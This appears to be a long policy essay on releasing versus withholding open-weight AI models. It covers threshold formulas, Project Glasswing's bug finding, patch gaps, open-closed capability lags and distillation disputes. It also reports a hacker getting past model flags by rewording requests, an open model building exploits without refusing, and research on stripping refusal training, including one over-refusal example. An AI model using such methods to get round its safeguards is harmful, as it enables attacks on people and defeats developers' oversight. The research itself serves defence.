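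Here *h* is the harm able attackers would do each year with the AI model, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes harm in later years count for less. The right-hand side is the extra harm these attackers do because release gives them the model sooner. *N*, the net value of everything else that release changes, equals the gains to defenders and ordinary users minus the harm done by opportunists and any permanent loss.

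In a made-up example with *h* and *N* both at 1 and Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the threshold is 0.65 per year, so release is better when able attackers would otherwise wait less than about 18 months on average. If publishing also brings an expected permanent loss of 0.5, *N* falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 1.65, a wait of about seven months. At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, release is better only without the permanent loss. If the harm from opportunists and the permanent loss together outweigh the benefits, *N* is negative and control is better however fast attackers find substitutes. Very large benefits can justify release even if attackers would never have found a substitute.

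The permanent loss is Commey's irreversibility term, which is counted once and covers damage that occurs because nobody can recall the copies. Any argument about lasting catastrophe depends mostly on this term, because at a discount rate of 0.35, harm ten years away counts for only about 3% of the same harm today and barely affects the yearly figures. Whoever uses the calculation has to decide how large the term is, and someone who fears an engineered pandemic can reasonably make it large enough to rule out release.

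The term might favour release more than this suggests, for two reasons. First, closed models can also cause lasting losses, for example if one company or government gains control over a system everyone depends on. Commey's baseline sets these losses to zero but varies them in later tests. Second, Commey keeps the irreversibility cost of release the same no matter how soon a rival will publish. If an equivalent model will be in permanent circulation next year anyway, it seems wrong to attribute the whole loss to the developer who published first.

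### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders and publish it later. Commey calls this a defender-first window. It provides a real head start only if the defenders put protection in place before able attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of that is

μ / (μ + λ*S*) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ*S*)τ)).

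The first part is the chance that defenders beat the attackers if the developer never publishes. The second part accounts for the deadline. In Commey's baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. They beat the attackers within a six-month window about 60% of the time and within a one-year window about 70%. Waiting forever would raise the chance only to 72%, because after a year one side has almost certainly finished. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, a one-year window works 11% of the time, and a longer one would not be noticeably better.

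A head start therefore depends far more on how fast defenders work than on the length of the delay. The formula describes a single typical deployment, so it doesn't show how many hospitals or water companies the selected defenders would protect. Commey includes that number separately.

### No policy wins everywhere

Commey compared four policies in a fuller version of the calculation, first at the baseline and then with 2,048 different combinations of assumptions. A higher score is better:

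| Policy | Score at the baseline | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then open release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The large gap between the two kinds of open release comes partly from safeguards that anyone with some skill could remove. Commey assumes that these safeguards do nothing against skilled attackers but deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and that they make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

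The percentages in the last column depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so 43.6% is not the probability that open release with safeguards is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones, it is best in 32.3%, almost level with open release with safeguards at 33.4%. Controlled access is best in only 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. The assumed benefits of openness matter about as much as the speed at which attackers find substitutes.

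Nobody has measured the quantities that would settle whether to publish a model or withhold it. Commey lists six, including how long able attackers and defenders each take to get a substitute, how much harm newly enabled opportunists would do, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, but that lag is not one of the six. An attacker might steal a model before a rival publishes one, and a defender might be unable to run a published model for months. Moonshot, for example, recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, and few small organisations own that many. Commey would have developers estimate these times for each group before they claim that withholding a model gains time or that publishing it helps defenders, and then reconsider if a foreign release or a fall in running costs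 changes the estimates.

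## The case for using the delay to build defences

People who take the third position expect dangerous capabilities to spread even if developers withhold their models, so they care most about what defenders do before that happens.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, sets out this view. She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release a new disease, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she doubts that governments can stop dangerous abilities from spreading indefinitely. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can watch the few companies at the frontier, but it would have to watch more people every year to stop everyone else from building a model that could help a novice engineer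 smallpox. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until officials have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes treating the gap between the best closed models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. She therefore supports some withholding, but not as a permanent solution. She admits that her plan could fail if AI advances too fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking.

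*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders could build in that time. It separates measures that change what AI can do, or who can get it, from adaptation, which reduces the harm done by a capability that has already spread. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a weapons maker's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to spot such emails, limit who can open sensitive files, and plant false documents among the real ones to make whatever the criminal steals less useful. These defences work equally well against a model whose safeguards have been removed. The paper argues that adaptation should complement limits on AI rather than replace them, and compares this to building flood defences while also cutting carbon emissions.

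On June 22, 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave similar advice. They told business leaders to patch faster, deal with unsupported systems and rehearse for breaches. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They acknowledged that none of the advice was new.

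The agencies didn't discuss whether governments could stop dangerous models from spreading. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took their statement as an admission that governments couldn't. He described a fairly unskilled hacker in Ethiopia who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past each flag by rewording the request. Better security would have helped protect those companies whichever model the hacker used.

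Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks and want to make it central. They also expect human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, to determine how quickly AI affects society. This is partly reassuring, but hospitals and water companies also have to change to defend themselves, whereas a criminal working alone does not need an organisation's approval to use AI.

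### Why a patch works against every copy

Software patches work equally well against models with and without safeguards, because a flaw is useless to attackers once a defender has fixed it, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* explains. Patching also holds up better than safeguards inside a model's weights when some people don't cooperate. If 10,000 people have a model and 1% remove its safeguards, those 100 people can use it against anyone. If 10,000 hospitals run a program and 1% fail to install a fix, 100 are exposed and the other 9,900 are safe from that flaw. The difference is smaller when systems are connected, because an attacker who breaks into one company can sometimes reach its customers.

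Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks AI could end a long-standing advantage for attackers. An attacker needed only one flaw, and a browser has too much code for defenders to check all of it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says the old aim was to make attacks too expensive for almost everyone, because eliminating them seemed unrealistic. Zero-days are flaws that defenders don't yet know about. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, a defender who searches first can fix the ones an attacker would have used.

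Programmers keep adding code, which brings new flaws, and better models find flaws that earlier ones missed. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Defenders therefore have to repeat the search with each new generation of models, preferably before attackers get equally capable ones.

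### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. By May 22 they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

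Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Far fewer flaws reached the end of that process:

| Open-source flaws, by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
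| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it expected many more patches soon.

Anthropic's public ledger shows few fixes. By November 2, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings of all severities and published entries for 7,349 of them, as the security company VulnCheck found in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Removing duplicates and withdrawn reports left 5,276 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

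The ledger probably undercounts fixes. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work, about twice the number in the ledger. If a finding is a duplicate, somebody else may have already fixed the flaw. The open-source figures also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Some findings need no fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Even so, 442 fixes would be only about 8% of the 5,276 entries.

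Defenders seem to have used the time well when they had paid staff and controlled their own code. In three weeks, companies patched more than 2,100 flaws with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7. Volunteers had to wait for someone to verify each report and then find time to fix the flaw. In October, Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers check the findings themselves, which reduces Anthropic's backlog but gives the volunteers more work.

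By then the head start was over, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August.

### The patch gap

A published fix can help attackers before it protects users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla puts security fixes, described as ordinary improvements, into Firefox's public source code before it ships the new version. Someone who compares the old code with the new can work out the flaw while everyone is still running the old version. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap.

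The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could turn public security fixes into attacks before users received them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe the test in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told the model to look for fixes that users didn't have yet, but let it choose the flaws and plan the attack. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

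GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. The model never refused, and no provider's safeguards intervened, although the team had described the task as a security exercise.

The six successes are not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a pending fix with an unpublished one that got the model past Firefox's remaining protections. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after the team spent roughly the same amount.

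Even with these limits, the result counts against the third position. Mozilla had used its head start better than almost anyone, and a model that anyone can download still broke into its browser five months later. Hiding the source code may not help either. In an earlier test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

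Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but a week is still longer than the model needed. The study doesn't establish whether open-weight models favour attackers overall, and Ament and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Installing the fixes

Browsers update themselves, but someone has to install the updates for much other software. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If organisations patched at a constant rate, nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws would still be unpatched after six months. The data date from February 2026, before Glasswing began,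 so they can't show whether Glasswing made defenders faster.

Attackers are much quicker. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, cites figures from the security company Rapid7 on 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure. Most flaws are never exploited, so three days is not typical of flaws in general. AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked, which suggests that slow patching was a serious weakness even without AI.

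Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. That is long enough to write and install many patches if somebody finds the flaws at the start. But each flaw must also be checked and reported within that time, and unsupported systems may never receive a fix. A longer delay helps little if defenders are slow, as the formula for a defender-first window implied.

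Some companies now try to protect their customers before attackers can study a fix. Saini's *AI Openness* describes how they collect flaws privately, prepare repairs under embargo and send them to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public gets them. This shortens the patch gap for these customers but leaves everyone else waiting. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe would rather spread the best AI models widely among defenders, even if attackers sometimes get them too. Toner would still delay open releases. Both support building defences, but they disagree about who should have the best models in the meantime.

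### Slower defences in biology

Some biological defences also work whichever model an attacker uses. In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Even with perfect instructions from a model whose safeguards have been removed, an attacker still needs the DNA. Unlike a software patch, this defence depends on nearly every supplier taking part, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen, though there are far fewer DNA suppliers than people who can download a model.

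Toner suggests screening, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks, though she cautions that she isn't a biosecurity expert. She gives no timetable, but such measures have tended to take longer than six or seven months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for screening rules, which were due to bind federally funded buyers in spring 2025, about 18 months later. That May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in Britain and the United States, and making enough doses took longer.

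For biology, early forecasting matters more than a short delay in release. If a defence takes three years to build and rivals match a dangerous model after six months, work on the defence has to start two and a half years before the first such model exists. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

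## How fast capabilities spread and whether they stay

The value of withholding a model and the time defenders have to prepare both depend on how soon others get the same capability. They can get it by several routes, which differ in how many people benefit and whether anyone could later reverse the spread.

### The routes

Capabilities spread fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download an identical copy the same day.

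A thief who copies the weights from a developer's servers gets the same file but has good reasons to keep it secret, so few others would benefit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

Distillation can spread a model's capabilities without anyone copying its weights. A company sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the answers and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model also shows its reasoning, the company can train on that too, so its model learns how to reach an answer. The company still needs a good model to start from, and that model can't learn much from requests the stronger model refuses.

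A rival can also develop the capability independently. Public research makes this easier, but the leading companies now publish much less of it. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. They expect the leading companies' technical advances to spread mostly through leaks, employees who change jobs and rivals who make the same discoveries independently.

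### Cheaper training

Independent development also gets easier because training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. If a developer spends *i* dollars on computing, hardware turns the money into a number of calculations, *H*(*i*), and the training method turns those calculations into performance, *p*:

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would multiply the cost of reaching that level after *t* months by

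2^−(*t*/24 + *t*/9).

The cost of training a model to recognise 93% of the images in a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. This was slightly more than the expected fall over four years, a factor of about 160.

Such improvements have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model, including the companies already in the lead. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some capability X. As training improves, the large developer gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By then, the large developer has moved well beyond X.

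OpenAI's releases of August 2025 appear to show that newer models can surpass older ones with less computing, while the most capable models still use more. Epoch AI's figures suggest that training the open-weight gpt-oss-120b took less than a quarter of the computing used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet it scored 141 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 126 for GPT-4. Two days later, OpenAI released the closed GPT-5, which scored 150. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used far more computing than either model, but labels that estimate speculative.

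The leaders can widen their lead by spending more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. But a lead matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, which left little room to improve, so later developers could catch up. Some dangerous tasks may have a ceiling too. Once a model can explain everything a novice needs to know to make a particular weapon, a better model adds little, and a developer far behind the leaders overall could still match them on that task.

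### How long the lag is

The usual measure of diffusion is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimated this lag at four months on average between January and May 2026, up slightly from its estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

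That rule favors open models. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

Government evaluators got similar results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four months on 70 short tasks and by seven months on simulated attacks on whole networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, for general capability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, for hacking (CAISI's *Assessment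 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)).

Most other measurements also put the lag between two and seven months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) used a different general index and found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the hacking lag for the newer GLM-5.3 in *The Epoch Brief*. The most recent figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3, 2026.

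| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average over five months | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
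| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |

### Why the measurements differ

Some of the variation between estimates comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. An average over many days, like Epoch's, includes these waits, while a release-day figure does not.

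The choice of tests probably matters more. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, but not easily on tests whose questions are secret. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty set-ups there can lower the scores.

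CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which avoids that problem, and still found a similar pattern. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own private test of translating programs into other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests also differ in difficulty, so secrecy may not explain the whole change in the gap. But Epoch AI also accepts that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

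Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring all of AI's history with one set of tests, because each test is useful only for a particular era. If a test is too hard for every model or too easy for the good ones, it can't show a lag between closed and open models. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 followed that summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

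It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's hacking figures and yaroslavvb's index suggest that it is, and the lag on yaroslavvb's index has fallen from almost ten months in December 2024. But Epoch's average rose slightly, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found the lag growing since January 2025. Mozilla calculated that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That estimate is unreliable because small errors in either rate would change it a lot.

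Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in reliability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. Kimi K3 was also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

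Open models partly make up for this by being cheap. AISI estimated the cost of one long run on its simulated networks from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Cost per run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network as the other models, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help only with steps that a model sometimes completes by luck.

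All these figures also depend on a few companies' decisions to publish. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice as far as the best Chinese one. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, the lag could nearly double without any change in what they can build. Closed developers may also reach a capability level privately months before they release anything, so defenders they warn early could have more time to prepare than the measured lag.

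### The dispute over distillation

How much developers could lengthen the lag depends partly on how rivals catch up. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

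The agencies describe a grey market of middlemen, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from and get around regional bans. Teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data.

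China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). In July the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale, the breach of the companies' terms and the evasion of their controls.

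There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling them. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026)).

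The public evidence doesn't settle this. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two for later versions of its models, but R1's success can't be due to them, because R1 came out in January 2025.

The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 became public around June 9, went offline on June 12 and began to return on July 1, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. That leaves less than three weeks of public access, which could be enough for fine-tuning, but Moonshot must have done most of the long pretraining stage before then.

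Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using less than a tenth of the training compute. If algorithms improved as quickly as they did in image recognition, six months of progress would explain only a small part of that reduction. Distillation could explain some of the rest. But by the same estimates, GPT-5 beat xAI's Grok 4 with about an eighth as much compute, so differences of about this size also occur between American companies.

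The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusations that it learned from another model's answers. Such a model might well be weaker where the other model refuses to answer. But Kimi K3 might equally be weaker because Moonshot had less computing power or cared more about other tasks.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came within five points of Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index, although Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. This suggests that distilling the best model isn't always necessary to come close to it. Z.ai may still have learned from public models, since the agencies say it took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Blocking distillation would therefore probably slow rivals down, but nobody knows by how much.

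### What stays and what fades

A copied file doesn't wear out, and even if every copy of a model vanished, developers could probably recreate its capabilities. Suppose that training a model as good as GPT-4 cost $100 million in 2023 and that the cost falls at the rates Pilz and colleagues give. By 2028 it would be about $174,000. Their rate for algorithmic progress comes from image recognition, so the figure is only illustrative, but at a similar pace, many organisations could rebuild a lost model within a decade.

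Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs enough hardware to run them. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that was about half the size of the full weights. Even that version would fill the memory of at least six Nvidia H200s, one of the types of data-centre chip CAISI used. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Forkast (2026). Stored at one byte each, they would need at least 20 H200s.

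Running such a model well also takes some skill. CAISI had to reproduce Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly. The model's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a particular instruction from the developer.

These obstacles stop many casual users, but a well-funded group can rent the chips and hire people who know how to use them. The obstacles also shrink as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve. In 2023, people could use GPT-4 only through services that OpenAI or its partner Microsoft controlled. Two years later, anyone with one high-end chip could run gpt-oss-120b, which scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index.

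The ability to run many copies of a model spreads more slowly than the model itself, because publishing a model doesn't give anyone a data centre. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which is one reason American officials care about chip controls. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their greater computing power for defence, by running more copies or faster ones than an attacker can.

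Whether an old model stays dangerous depends on whether the harm requires absolute capability (what the model can do) or relative capability (how that compares with what other people, especially defenders, can do at the time). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index in October, when the best closed models scored 171. It will be able to do the same things in 2030, but its relative capability will almost certainly be much lower.

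Relative capability matters most when attacker and defender are competing directly, such as to find the same flaw first. A bank that searches its systems every week with the newest models may face little risk from a model several years old. Absolute capability is enough when nobody is defending. The simulated network that Kimi K3 took over had no active defenders, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. It will keep that ability as long as such systems exist.

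In biology, a lead may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Hardware may also be less of an obstacle in biology. DeepMind trained an early version of AlphaFold, its protein-structure model, with about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

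## Why safety training is easy to remove or leave out

Refusal training changes a model's behavior much more than its knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how a nerve agent works still has whatever it learned about nerve agents in pretraining.

Three papers from 2024 offer explanations of why safety training is so easy to remove. One explanation is based on the model's internal activity, another on the words it produces, and the third on the data it learned from.

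### Refusal as a single signal

While a language model processes a request, its internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a pattern of activity as a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal states of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the model largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

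The models' other abilities barely changed. Without its refusals, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. Scores did fall consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, with Llama 3 70B dropping from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the test's questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

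The largest of the 13 models had 72 billion weights, and Arditi and colleagues cautioned that larger models might differ. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports that refusal rates in GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights, fell by 41 to 89 percentage points with no detected loss of capability. Some refusals of violent, sexual and hateful requests survived.

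Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has its own direction, though they all share a common core. *Minionese* (2026) describes work that separates the signal for recognising harm from the signal for refusing. After someone suppresses a model's refusals, the model may therefore still represent a request internally as harmful but answer it anyway.

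### The first few words

Refusals tend to begin in the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put 330 harmful requests to a chat version of Llama 2, and 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the base version's answers with the opening words of a refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though the base version had no safety training. With the base version of Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

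Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mostly changes how a model's answers begin. The two chat models they studied differed from their base versions far more in the first few words of an answer than later on. This change can be enough to make a model look safe, because pretraining had already taught both models that text opening with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. The example answers people write don't start helping with a crime and then refuse partway through. When developers score the model's own answers instead, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the dangerous part, so the scoring never corrects what it would do there.

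Someone who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples mainly has to change those opening words. In one experiment, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six small updates to the weights. Models can be trained to depend less on the opening words for safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training examples made the overall suppression of unsafe text about three times as strong, with much of the gain deep into the answer.

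### The pull of the larger body of data

Developers pretrain a model on vastly more text than they use to teach it to refuse. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this imbalance makes refusals fragile. Suppose a model has learned from a pretraining set of size *N*₁ and a safety set of size *N*₂, and someone then disturbs it with a little further training. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how far the model's behaviour moves away from each set. The theory predicts that, roughly,

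*N*₁ · Δ₁ = *N*₂ · Δ₂.

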